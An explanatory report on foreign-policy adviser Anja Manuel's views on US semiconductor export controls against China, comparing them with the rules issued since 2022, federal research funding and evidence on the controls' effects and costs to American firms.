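# Anja Manuel's Views on Semiconductor Export Controls against China

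## Who Anja Manuel is and what the chip controls do

Anja Manuel is an American foreign-policy adviser and former diplomat who has written and spoken about technological competition between the United States and China since 2019. Some of that work is about semiconductors, the chips that run computers, phones and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the US government's efforts to keep the most advanced ones out of China. The government's main tool is the export control, a rule that forbids selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. Manuel accepts such controls if they are narrow and allies share them, but she thinks American investment in research matters more.

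Manuel's public record on chips is fairly small, consisting of one policy paper, one op-ed, and several interviews and panels. Some of it predates the current rules.

### Career

From 2005 to 2007 Manuel worked at the State Department as special assistant to Nicholas Burns, then under secretary for political affairs, with responsibility for Asia policy. Before that she was a lawyer at WilmerHale, according to *Anja Manuel*, her biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. She later founded the consulting firm Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, former national security adviser Stephen Hadley and former defense secretary Robert Gates, all of whom had served in Republican administrations. Her book *This Brave New World*, on India, China and the United States, came out in 2016.

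She is also executive director of the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan foreign-policy forum, and of the Aspen Security Forum, its public conference. She is a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. Her biography appears among the 2021–2022 documents of the US Department of Defense's Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers.

None of the biographies names a client of the firm, in technology or any other industry. Aspen Security Forum's *Anja Manuel* describes the business as helping US companies "navigate international markets", and the other biographies use almost the same words. The Org's *Anja Manuel*, an undated page on a site of company organisation charts, lists her as a director of Ripple, a digital payments company, though the listing may be out of date. That is her own board seat, not a client of the firm. Export controls affect American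 companies that sell abroad, so the firm's work is useful context for her views, but it is not evidence of why she holds them.

### Her statements in order

Three of her statements came before 7 October 2022, when the US government announced its broad controls on advanced chips for China:

- **24 May 2019.** In a TEDx talk in Palo Alto, which Freeman Spogli Institute's *How to Win the Technology Race with China* summarises, she argued that the United States should compete with China instead of closing its own system.
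- **17 October 2019.** Manuel, Singh and Paine (2019), in *Compete, Contest and Collaborate*, a Stanford paper, called for narrow export controls and for a "Tech 10", a group of technology powers that would coordinate controls, investment rules and research. The paper reappeared in January 2020 as a chapter by Manuel, Singh and Paine (2020), in *Compete, Contest, and Collaborate*, part of an Aspen volume.
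- **Early 2021.** In The Wire China's *Anja Manuel on Why the US Needs to Play Offense*, she called it "fanciful" to think that export controls could settle the technology competition. The interview carries no date, but she described the Biden administration as just starting to review orders from Donald Trump's last weeks in office.

The rest came after the October 2022 rules:

- **2023.** In an op-ed, The Hill's *Winning the great race on technology*, she urged Congress to pay for the research that it had authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.
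- **2023.** Bloomberg's *The ‘Tech War’ With China Is More of a Great Race* is an interview about AI, semiconductors and blockchain. The introduction contains a forecast that trade sanctions will not hold Beijing off for long, but those are the interviewer's words and not hers.
- **16 July 2024.** On a panel at her own conference, which Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024) transcribes, she argued for defining "strategic" technology as narrowly as possible. The other panellists were Alan Estevez, then the official in charge of export controls, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former Deputy Secretary of State Stephen Biegun.
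- **January 2025.** Days after the Chinese AI app DeepSeek had shaken stock markets, she told The Washington Times (2025) that the United States does not need to dominate every area of technology.
- **14 May 2025.** She gave an interview on data centres, AI infrastructure and competition with China. The summary from the Hoover Institution (2025) has no mention of export controls.

There is no known statement of hers on chip controls from late 2025 or 2026.

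Manuel made the "fanciful" remark in early 2021, when the controls in question were the first Trump administration's restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei and on some chipmaking equipment, so she was not judging the later rules. She came closest to judging those in The Hill, where she wrote, more mildly, that the attempt to "hobble" China had made "important inroads" but was fast reaching its limits.

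### Why advanced chips matter for AI

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which developers spread across thousands of chips working at once. Faster chips and faster links between them let a developer train a bigger model in the same time for the same money. A developer whose chips run at a third of the speed needs at least three times as many, plus the electricity and networking to run them all.

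Schmidt made this case at Aspen in 2024, arguing that AI systems improve with scale and that China could not reach American scale without spending vastly more. He put the American advantage in chip performance at two to three times and expected it to grow to five and then ten times as Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, released new models. Schmidt was not neutral, since he had chaired the government commission that recommended limiting China's access to chips.

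Manuel told The Wire China that semiconductors were the most important technology, because whoever has the most advanced ones has the processing power for AI. In 2019, she and her colleagues wrote that China consumed half of the world's semiconductors but produced only about 3%, against an official goal of 70% by 2025. They called it imperative that the United States keep its edge, but Manuel questions how far export controls alone can preserve it.

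### What the October 2022 rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rules on 7 October 2022. They restrict chips, chipmaking machines, and the work of Americans.

BIS required a licence for any chip that met two thresholds. The first was a computing power score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, met both. It performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and it transfers data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS also restricted goods bound for Chinese supercomputers.

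Chipmaking equipment comes mainly from American, Japanese and Dutch firms. Estevez said at Aspen that BIS restricted this equipment too because China has the engineers and factories to make the forbidden chips itself if it gets the right machines. BIS again targeted advanced technology, so a Chinese factory making older kinds of chips could still buy most of what it needed.

The controls also require US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if no American product is involved. An American engineer may therefore need a licence to service a foreign-built machine in such a factory.

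The controls can accurately be described as either narrow or broad, because they forbid few chips but cover a long list of firms and activities involved in making them. The Biden administration's slogan was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict control of a few technologies. Estevez defended the rules in those terms, saying that they caught only a handful of high-end chips and that the vast majority of the world's chips could go to China without a licence. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* describes the scope as very broad, because BIS went after the entire supply chain for AI chips.

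### How the rules reach foreign companies

Two older instruments give the controls much of their force. One is the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign firms and bodies to which US exports need a licence. Because it applies to customers rather than products, it can cut a company off from ordinary goods. Manuel and colleagues used Huawei as their example. When BIS listed the company in May 2019, Huawei lost Intel's chips, Google's Android operating system and access to the American market for 5G mobile networks. They thought the 5G concern was legitimate, but that cutting off Android did nothing for national security and hurt American companies.

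A listing alone does not stop a Taiwanese or Korean firm from selling the listed customer goods made outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule closes much of that gap by extending US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. For example, if a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip with American software and has a Taiwanese factory make it on American machines, the chip falls under US rules even though it never enters the United States. The Progressive Policy Institute says foreign companies must comply or risk losing American semiconductor technology.

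That threat is weaker against foreign firms that can do without American technology. They can make the sales that Washington has forbidden their American rivals to make, a practice known as backfill. Backfill is one reason the US government wanted Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own controls, which both later did.

### What has changed since 2022

Nvidia responded to the first rules by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its AI chips with links slow enough to fall below the communication threshold. In October 2023 BIS dropped that threshold, which brought both chips under control. It also added a test of computing power relative to chip size and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20.

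On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI system. It also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment, added 140 names to the Entity List and applied the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made machines.

The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easy terms for close allies, limits on quantity for most other countries and a continued bar on China. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

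The administration then stopped exports of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, Trump said he would also let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. Under the formula in the 2022 rules, the H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the original threshold.

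AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) sets out the conditions of the permission. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed H200 applications one by one, subject to security requirements. The chips are made in Taiwan and shipped to China through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

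Sales began slowly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped but did not explain why. Nvidia has also left such sales out of its next forecast, as Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

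The most likely explanation is China's restrictions on H200 imports, which are meant to reduce its dependence on American technology, although Nvidia has not confirmed this. In November, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

The US permission still stands as of early December 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Shortly before that, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict China's remote use of advanced chips. Kurland (2026) led a discussion of that move in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treated a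 withdrawal of the H200 licences as one possible future, but rated a muddle between looser and tighter controls as more likely.

Manuel is not known to have commented publicly on the H200, but at Aspen in 2024 she had already complained that accounts of the two economies separating tend to leave out what China does. Her example was a Chinese directive, nicknamed "Delete America", that tells state-owned enterprises and some of the country's biggest companies to remove American technology, especially hardware, from their systems.

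## Slowing China down or investing at home

Manuel begins her argument for putting research ahead of export controls with history. She told The Wire China in 2021 that the country with the best technology tends to lead, citing gunpowder and the compass for China, and steamboats and repeating firearms for Britain. She has repeated the point with small variations ever since. She says the United States and its allies have led in technology for decades, and that China is now catching up quickly.

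The examples show that technology and power often go together, but not that power depends on inventing the technology first. China had gunpowder and the compass long before Europe did, and European states then used both to build overseas empires. A lead in research may be worth little to a country that is slow to use the results.

Manuel compares the competition to a race, which a runner can win by hobbling the rival or by running faster. Export controls are a way to hobble China. Running faster mostly means federal research funding, though in 2021 she also wanted tax credits for the most important technologies, nationwide broadband and grants for science students.

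Manuel's doubts about hobbling China come from how companies now make and sell chips. During the Cold War, she told The Wire China, the United States could contain nuclear technology and even the most advanced chips, because those chips mostly went into missiles. Today's best chips run commercial AI systems, and factories in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere make them, even if American companies design them. She therefore called it "fanciful" to rely on export controls.

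Her comparison overstates how well the Cold War controls worked. Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom, but the study *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that key technologies still reached the USSR. On balance, this probably supports her conclusion, since the study finds today's controls similarly porous.

Her point about foreign factories is weaker, because China mostly can't get advanced chips by buying from a country that refused to join the American controls. Too few firms make the necessary machines. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, counts five, all in the United States or allied countries, in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Schmidt similarly said at Aspen in 2024 that he thought the controls worked because the Dutch company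 ASML has a monopoly that China cannot replicate, whereas software and common chips offer no such control point.

### How her wording changed

Manuel softened her criticism of the controls after October 2022. In 2021 she had called it "futile" to try to keep American technology in and Chinese collaborations out. By 2023, in The Hill, she credited the controls with "important inroads" and did not say what limits they were about to reach. At Aspen in 2024 she presented hobbling China and investing at home side by side, said Estevez and his team were working on the first, and spent her time on the second.

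She has not explained the change, but the rules became much stronger in between. She did not call for repeal on any of these occasions. In The Hill, she complained that the government and Congress had put most of their energy into slowing China down.

Alex Lo, a columnist at the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong, treated the word "hobble" in the Aspen remarks as an unguarded admission by someone in a high place. In *The failure of US industrial policy and 'China containment' looms*, Lo wrote that the remarks confirmed what many people in China already believed, that Washington was trying to win by injuring its rival. Lo equated hobbling with "China containment" and running faster with industrial policy.

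Her words can fairly be read as an admission that the controls are meant to slow China. They were not a slip, since she was speaking on a public panel and had used the same word in The Hill a year earlier. Estevez said on the same stage that he wanted to control whatever could "impede China's ability" to make high-end AI chips.

### Her figures for research

The CHIPS and Science Act authorised the research money that Manuel wants, about $174 billion for science over five years, but left it to later budgets to provide the funds. Congress funded the semiconductor industry's subsidies in the act itself, as Widder points out in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026). Manuel attributed the difference, in The Washington Times, to basic science not having many lobbyists.

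She wrote in The Hill that funding was nearly $3 billion short of the targets for 2023 and that the request for 2024 was over $5 billion short. Both figures match the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. The update covers the Energy Department's Office of Science, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities. Congress authorised $22.4 billion for the three in fiscal year 2023 but provided $19.6 billion. For 2024 the Biden administration asked for $21.7 billion, $5.1 billion below the target.

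Her claim that a dollar of government research brings at least five dollars of benefit to society is harder to check, because she attributed it to "several studies" without naming any. Even if the figure is right on average, it doesn't show how much benefit an extra dollar for AI or chip research would bring, or how soon.

She also wrote that non-defence research made up almost 6% of the federal budget in the 1960s but less than 2% in recent decades. Much of the 1960s money went to the Moon programme, which makes that peak a demanding standard.

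The weakest of her figures are in a comparison she made at Aspen in 2024, between "something like 19 billion" for NSF and its partners and $50 billion of research spending in China. The American number is about right for the three agencies, but they account for a small part of federal research. The president's request for 2026 included $112.9 billion for research at the Defense Department alone, or 62% of the federal total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Manuel did not say what the Chinese figure covers, so the two numbers do not show that China's government outspends the American one on research.

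### What Congress has funded since

Congress has fallen further behind its own funding targets since her op-ed. It gave NSF over $800 million less in 2024 than in 2023, partly because a one-time supplement had run out. The gap for the three agencies grew to more than $8 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*.

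In January 2025 Manuel said that restoring the science money was one of the best things the new Trump administration could do. The administration instead proposed to cut NSF's budget by 57% for 2026. Congress refused and made much smaller changes, which Zhang (2026) sets out in *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts*. NSF got $8.75 billion, a cut of 3.4%, while the Office of Science rose to $8.4 billion and NIST to $1.18 billion. Excluding projects that members of Congress add for their own districts and states, the three agencies' total was about $18.3 billion, down from about $19.2 billion in 2023. Widder calculates that NSF's budget, adjusted for inflation, is back to its 2006 level.

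Over the past year, NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

The 2027 budget is not yet final. The president asked for a 54% cut to NSF, and a House committee approved $7 billion in May, as AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports. Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase in November. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026).

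Manuel was therefore right that Congress would not fund what it had authorised, and the shortfall is now much larger than the one she complained about. This does not show whether export controls contributed to it.

### Whether controls and research compete

Schmidt and Estevez both saw more value in slowing China down than Manuel seems to. Schmidt told the Aspen audience that the closest China could get to Nvidia's A100 was the A100s it already had, stolen ones, and inferior copies. He expected the gap to widen to as much as tenfold.

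That forecast depends on both of Manuel's methods. The controls limit China to older chips, but the gap widens only because Nvidia keeps releasing better ones. Schmidt is therefore partly arguing for faster American innovation, although Nvidia is a private company and Manuel was asking for federal research money.

Estevez agreed with Manuel that the United States has to play "offense and defense". He compared himself to a middle linebacker, a defensive player in American football, and compared the officials who hand out chip subsidies to quarterbacks and running backs, who play offense. The government can do both jobs if different people do them, unless both jobs need the same scarce resource.

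Slowing China down and investing at home hardly compete for money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for BIS and $8.8 billion for NSF. Abolishing BIS would close about a twentieth of the $8 billion research gap. At Aspen, Estevez asked for only an extra $75 million a year, plus $100 million for a better computer system. Science budgets fell short for other reasons, including a 2023 law that capped federal spending and the White House's later attempts to make deep cuts.

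Controls and domestic investment are more likely to compete for political attention. Manuel wrote in The Hill that some people wanted to cut the science funding drastically because constraining China was cheaper. She didn't name them, but anyone who reasons this way is treating controls as a substitute for research. Still, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act less than three months before BIS issued the October 2022 rules, so the government could pursue both at once.

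Chips are also scarce. McGuire said in the 2026 podcast that every American AI company was short of computing power, which made sales to China harder to justify. If a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China goes to an American developer instead, the control helps the United States advance faster. Controls can also slow the United States down when they cost American companies revenue that would have paid for research.

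### DeepSeek and talks with China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that came close to the best American ones. Manuel told The Washington Times that week that the Chinese, "despite our best efforts", were "really world-class at AI". She thought the model was virtually as good as the American ones and better in some areas.

Her phrase "despite our best efforts" suggests that she thought the controls had disappointed, but her published remarks on DeepSeek did not mention the controls. She concluded that the United States should pay for more research, and that it had "no choice" but to let AI develop for the benefit of both economies while talking to China about uses of AI that could endanger national security, which she did not list. Six months earlier, at Aspen, she had said that the official US-China dialogue on AI was not progressing as well as the military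 dialogue.

DeepSeek is weaker evidence against the controls than it first seemed. Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 until October 2023, so a model released in January 2025 is a poor test of the tighter rules. McGuire said DeepSeek had not surprised him, because developers could still build a good model with relatively few chips. He expected the controls to hurt more as the best models needed more computing power. He also doubted the low cost DeepSeek had claimed, and mentioned private estimates of around $500 million.

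### How far the controls have slowed China

The evidence is clearest for chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, McGuire compared the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's, close to the factor of five that Schmidt had forecast for that year. Huawei did not plan to surpass its own best chip until the end of 2027, and by then Nvidia planned to sell one 26 times as powerful as Huawei's new chip. McGuire also put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips, compared with about 5 million for Nvidia.

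Huawei's history supports McGuire, although he helped run the policy he was defending and some analysts thought Huawei could make millions of chips a year. In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it. The Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. By McGuire's account, the cutoff kept Huawei from producing any AI chips until 2024, and the one it produced then was substantially worse. The cutoff was already in force when Manuel called it fanciful to rely on export controls.

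Chinese AI models lag much less than Chinese chips do. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast with McGuire, had supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them after DeepSeek. He estimated that the models were three to six months behind. McGuire gave no figure of his own but pointed out that Chinese AI companies themselves complain about a shortage of computing power.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers have found ways around the controls. They smuggle chips, and when McGuire spoke they could also legally rent American ones through cloud services. The US government is now trying to close these routes. The Commerce Department's recent restrictions on remote use target overseas data centres, according to Tang's *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if advanced Nvidia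 chips turned out to have reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). Chatham House (2026) argues that closing these routes would not be enough, because AI progress now depends less on hardware than the policy assumes.

The controls may also have pushed China to build its own supply chain. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that reached this conclusion. FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that China's leaders wanted self-reliance before the controls existed. Both are probably right. Estevez said in 2024 that China was replacing American products partly because of US policy and partly because it wanted its own capacity anyway.

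Selling more chips to China has not clearly held back its own chip industry. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) said in November that Chinese companies had obtained and copied leading technology. EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026) reports that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would slow China's industry.

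Two other 2026 publications from CSIS come close to Manuel's position. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and he wants targeted restrictions alongside sustained investment. The CSIS column *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* uses Manuel's metaphor of a race and favors running faster.

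The importance of all this depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. Mallaby thinks it is worth little, because countries differ by more than that in how quickly they put AI to use in their economies and armed forces. McGuire replied that no advantage in using AI could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months, which he hoped the controls would eventually produce. Rhodium Group says the current debate centers on another possibility, that AI systems will speed up the development of their own successors. If they do, even a short lead could grow, and slowing China down would be worth more than Manuel has allowed.

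## How narrow the controls should be and what they cost US firms

Manuel would restrict technology that matters to national security and leave other trade with China alone. She has held this position since 2019 but has never published a list of the technologies it would restrict.

### Narrow tailoring

In 2019 Manuel and colleagues welcomed FIRRMA, a 2018 law that expanded government reviews of foreign investment. But they complained that it defined "critical technologies" very broadly and covered investors from every country, even NATO allies that raise no security concern. They wanted the export control reforms then under way to focus on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, without shutting down valuable international cooperation.

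They proposed an advisory panel of scientists and private companies to define the critical technologies and keep the definition up to date. Manuel repeated the idea to The Wire China in 2021, just after saying it was "increasingly hard" to tell military technology from civilian. If so, a rule against selling anything with a military use would cover most advanced technology. Her test therefore has to depend on a judgement of how much an item matters to security.

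BIS already takes advice from technical committees with industry members. Manuel's panel would have more power because it would define the technologies itself. Some of its members would work for companies that sell those technologies, and she has not explained how she would handle that conflict of interest.

At Aspen in 2024, Manuel discussed American business with China industry by industry. She had no security concerns about Starbucks, McDonald's or Nike, and she wanted food exports to continue. Schmidt took her to mean that technology was strategic and everything else was fine. She replied that "not even all of technology" was strategic, and that the more narrowly the government could define "strategic", the better.

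Estevez agreed and said he wanted Boeing to sell China 737 Max airliners but not MQ-25 military drones. That line is harder to draw for AI chips, because the same chip can run a shopping app or a military system.

The 2019 paper departs from the test in one respect, by also proposing narrow use of the Entity List to punish Chinese firms for forced technology transfer, economic espionage and protectionism. Such a listing can deny a company harmless goods, which Manuel and her colleagues objected to in Huawei's case.

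### The 2019 Huawei listing

BIS's listing of Huawei in May 2019 was partly a punishment. *Securing Technological Leadership*, a study for the New York Fed by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), recounts that BIS listed the company for violating US sanctions on Iran. Four months before the listing, the Justice Department had unsealed an indictment that also accused Huawei of stealing trade secrets from T-Mobile and other telecoms companies.

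Manuel and colleagues accepted the concern about 5G because the Chinese government could use Huawei's network equipment to spy on other countries or sabotage their infrastructure. They objected to Huawei losing access to Android. A Huawei phone that runs Android gives China's military nothing it would otherwise lack, and Google loses business when Huawei has to use something else. Their wording leaves it unclear whether they also objected to the loss of Intel's chips.

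Their example conflates two policies. The Entity List restricts what Huawei can buy from American suppliers, but it does not stop American phone companies from buying Huawei's network equipment. President Trump addressed the risk from that equipment in a separate executive order on the day the Commerce Department announced the listing. The government could therefore have kept Huawei out of American 5G networks without cutting it off from Android, which strengthens their objection.

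A defender of the listing could answer that hurting Huawei's phone business was useful because phone sales helped to pay for its work on chips and networks. But by that reasoning, almost any product sold to a large Chinese technology company would count as strategic.

### An AI chip and a machine for older chips

Manuel has not publicly applied her test to a particular chip or chipmaking machine, so her verdict on either is a matter of inference.

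The best AI chips would probably qualify for control. In 2019 Manuel and her colleagues named military AI among the main dangers of Chinese technological leadership, and said that an edge in semiconductors would affect all military technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China, doubts the military case. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he argues that there is no evidence that any military has gained a decisive capability from generative AI, and that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies. This is a fair reply to the bolder claims for the controls, but a government that waited for such evidence would be acting after the chips had shipped.

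Nvidia's H200 is a closer call. It is no longer the company's best product, since Nvidia has begun shipping its newer Vera Rubin systems. Triolo describes a "sliding scale" under which the limit would rise as the best chips improved, so that American companies could keep selling China somewhat older ones. That fits Manuel's wish for narrow definitions that experts keep revising, but an older chip remains just as useful to an army after a better one comes out.

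A machine for making older chips would probably fall outside the controls Manuel favors, because most such chips go into cars, appliances and other ordinary products. But some older machines can also make fairly advanced chips if a factory accepts higher costs. Estevez said Huawei's Ascend 910B, which he called a decent AI chip, was made with "brute force" production methods. Officials would have to consider what a Chinese factory could do with a machine, as well as what it was designed for.

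CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* differs from Manuel on chips. It credits the restrictions on chipmaking equipment with setting China back years, but argues that restrictions on the chips themselves have only accelerated China's efforts to build its own industry. The paper is judging whether a control works, while Manuel's test concerns what a control protects, so the two could easily reach different verdicts on the same control.

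### How small the yard was

With its "small yard, high fence" policy, the government promised much of what Manuel had asked for, and she said at Aspen that it was "trying really hard" to define strategic technology carefully.

Triolo argues that the range of controlled technologies was wide from the start. In 2022, Jake Sullivan, the Biden administration's national security adviser, promised to limit that range, but officials also treated chipmaking equipment, biotechnology and green technology as national security concerns. CNAS (2023) points out that Sullivan also changed the US goal from staying a couple of generations ahead of China to keeping "as large of a lead as possible". That goal makes it hard to keep the controls narrow, because almost anything that helps China's chip industry reduces the lead.

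Triolo's best example is the treatment of chip factories in the October 2022 rules. The rules classed 16- and 14-nanometre processors as advanced, although leading manufacturers had already moved on to the newer 7- and 5-nanometre generations. The factory restrictions therefore covered technology well behind the frontier, even though the restrictions on finished AI chips covered only a few products.

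Export controls later reached well beyond China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025).

Stephen Biegun told the Aspen audience that Chinese officials accept national security controls in principle but worry about a "creeping yard". He said companies also want clear lines so that they can plan. Manuel's panel might draw better lines, but constant revisions would add to the uncertainty.

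### Lost sales and lost research

Broad controls can also cost American companies money they would have spent on research. The moderator at Aspen, Demetri Sevastopulo of the Financial Times, said people in the business community make this argument. Estevez conceded that "we are definitely impacting revenue", but gave more weight to national security. He added that many of the affected companies were still doing quite well in China.

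Schmidt called the argument false and pointed out that Nvidia had just been the most valuable company in the world. Manuel answered that the complaint was about the equipment manufacturers. Schmidt accepted this but said the restricted machines were the ones that are hard to build. Manuel said nothing else in the exchange, and she did not herself say that the controls were reducing research.

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the worst case as a "death spiral", in which lost sales lead to less research, weaker products and further lost sales. China bought 31.4% of the world's semiconductors in 2022, and American companies supplied 53.4% of that market, so their sales to China made up about a sixth of chip purchases worldwide. The controls cover only part of that trade. ITIF (2025) modelled a hypothetical loss of all of it, so its results do not measure what the present rules cost.

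### What the New York Fed study measured

The best evidence on actual costs comes from Crosignani and colleagues, who studied 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS put a Chinese customer of an American company on one of its restricted lists. Within 20 days, shares in the 156 affected American suppliers had fallen 2.5% relative to the level predicted from market movements. The loss was $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total.

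The researchers compared the suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. The researchers confirmed that companies lose sales, but not that this leads companies to do less research, because the study did not measure research spending.

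The suppliers also ended more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and they formed at least 60% fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared further controls, or feared that an unlisted customer would resell their goods to a listed one. This is a problem for Manuel because a control that is written narrowly may be much broader in practice.

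The suppliers did not find new customers at home or in friendly countries to make up the difference. The listed Chinese companies adjusted more easily, by turning to Chinese suppliers and buying more from foreign ones such as the Dutch company ASML.

Triolo cites this study in arguing that the October 2022 controls will "cripple" American equipment makers. The study cannot support so strong a claim, because nearly all the listings came before those controls, and they affected suppliers in many industries. A listing also cuts off a customer, whereas much of the 2022 policy restricts particular products.

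### Equipment makers and Nvidia

Applied Materials is the largest American maker of chipmaking equipment. Its dependence on China grew after the October 2022 rules. China's share of its revenue peaked at 45% in the first quarter of fiscal 2024, according to Asianet Newsable. Chinese factories had good reason to stock up on machines for older chips before the rules tightened.

That quarter ended about six months before the Aspen panel, so Estevez had some basis for saying that companies were still doing well in China. The losses Manuel alluded to became clearer later. In November 2025, Applied Materials' chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told investors that several changes in trade rules had shrunk the Chinese market open to the company. China's share of its systems and services revenue fell to 28% for the year, according to MarketBeat (2025).

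China's share of a company's revenue can fall even when its sales there do not. In the quarter Applied Materials reported in August 2026, China provided 28% of revenue, down from 35% a year earlier, but total revenue grew by about 25% to $9.12 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026). On those figures, Chinese sales were roughly $2.6 billion in both periods, and all the growth came from elsewhere. Revenue in the following quarter was $10.41 billion, up 53%. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) attributes that increase to demand for AI.

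The company has record sales, so it is hard to argue that the controls have started a death spiral there, though it might have grown even faster without them.

Schmidt's point about Nvidia looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier. Licensed chips sold to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of the total. Operating expenses, which include research, rose by 57%. The company expects $130 billion in revenue next quarter without any sales of AI computing products for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

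The AI boom is hiding whatever the controls cost these companies. If demand elsewhere fell, they would miss their Chinese customers more.

### Directive 79

Manuel's "Delete America" example implies that Beijing was pushing American companies out anyway. She called the order "Directive 79" and said that Chinese organisations had started with hardware and were now moving on to software.

Four months earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the order required state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027, and that officials would not let executives make copies of it (Lin, 2024, *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology*). A public Chinese document with the same number does not mention removing foreign software, according to CSET's *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class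 Enterprises*, so the strongest claims about the order rest on the Journal's sources.

American companies lost market share in China. Tom's Hardware's *China wants to rid itself of Western tech by 2027* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise's share fell from 14.1% in 2018 to 4% in 2023, and Cisco's halved to 8% over about the same period. Much of that period came before the October 2022 rules, so chip controls can't be the whole explanation.

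However, these companies mostly sell servers and network equipment, so the directive explains little of what happened to the equipment makers Manuel had mentioned. Applied Materials' dependence on China peaked more than a year after the directive, which suggests that Chinese factories kept buying American machines when they could.

Her broader point about Beijing holds up better for AI chips, since China itself is now limiting H200 imports. CNAS argued in 2023 that the United States should keep China dependent on American technology so that Washington could cut off access when necessary. That strategy is harder to carry out if China is reluctant to buy.

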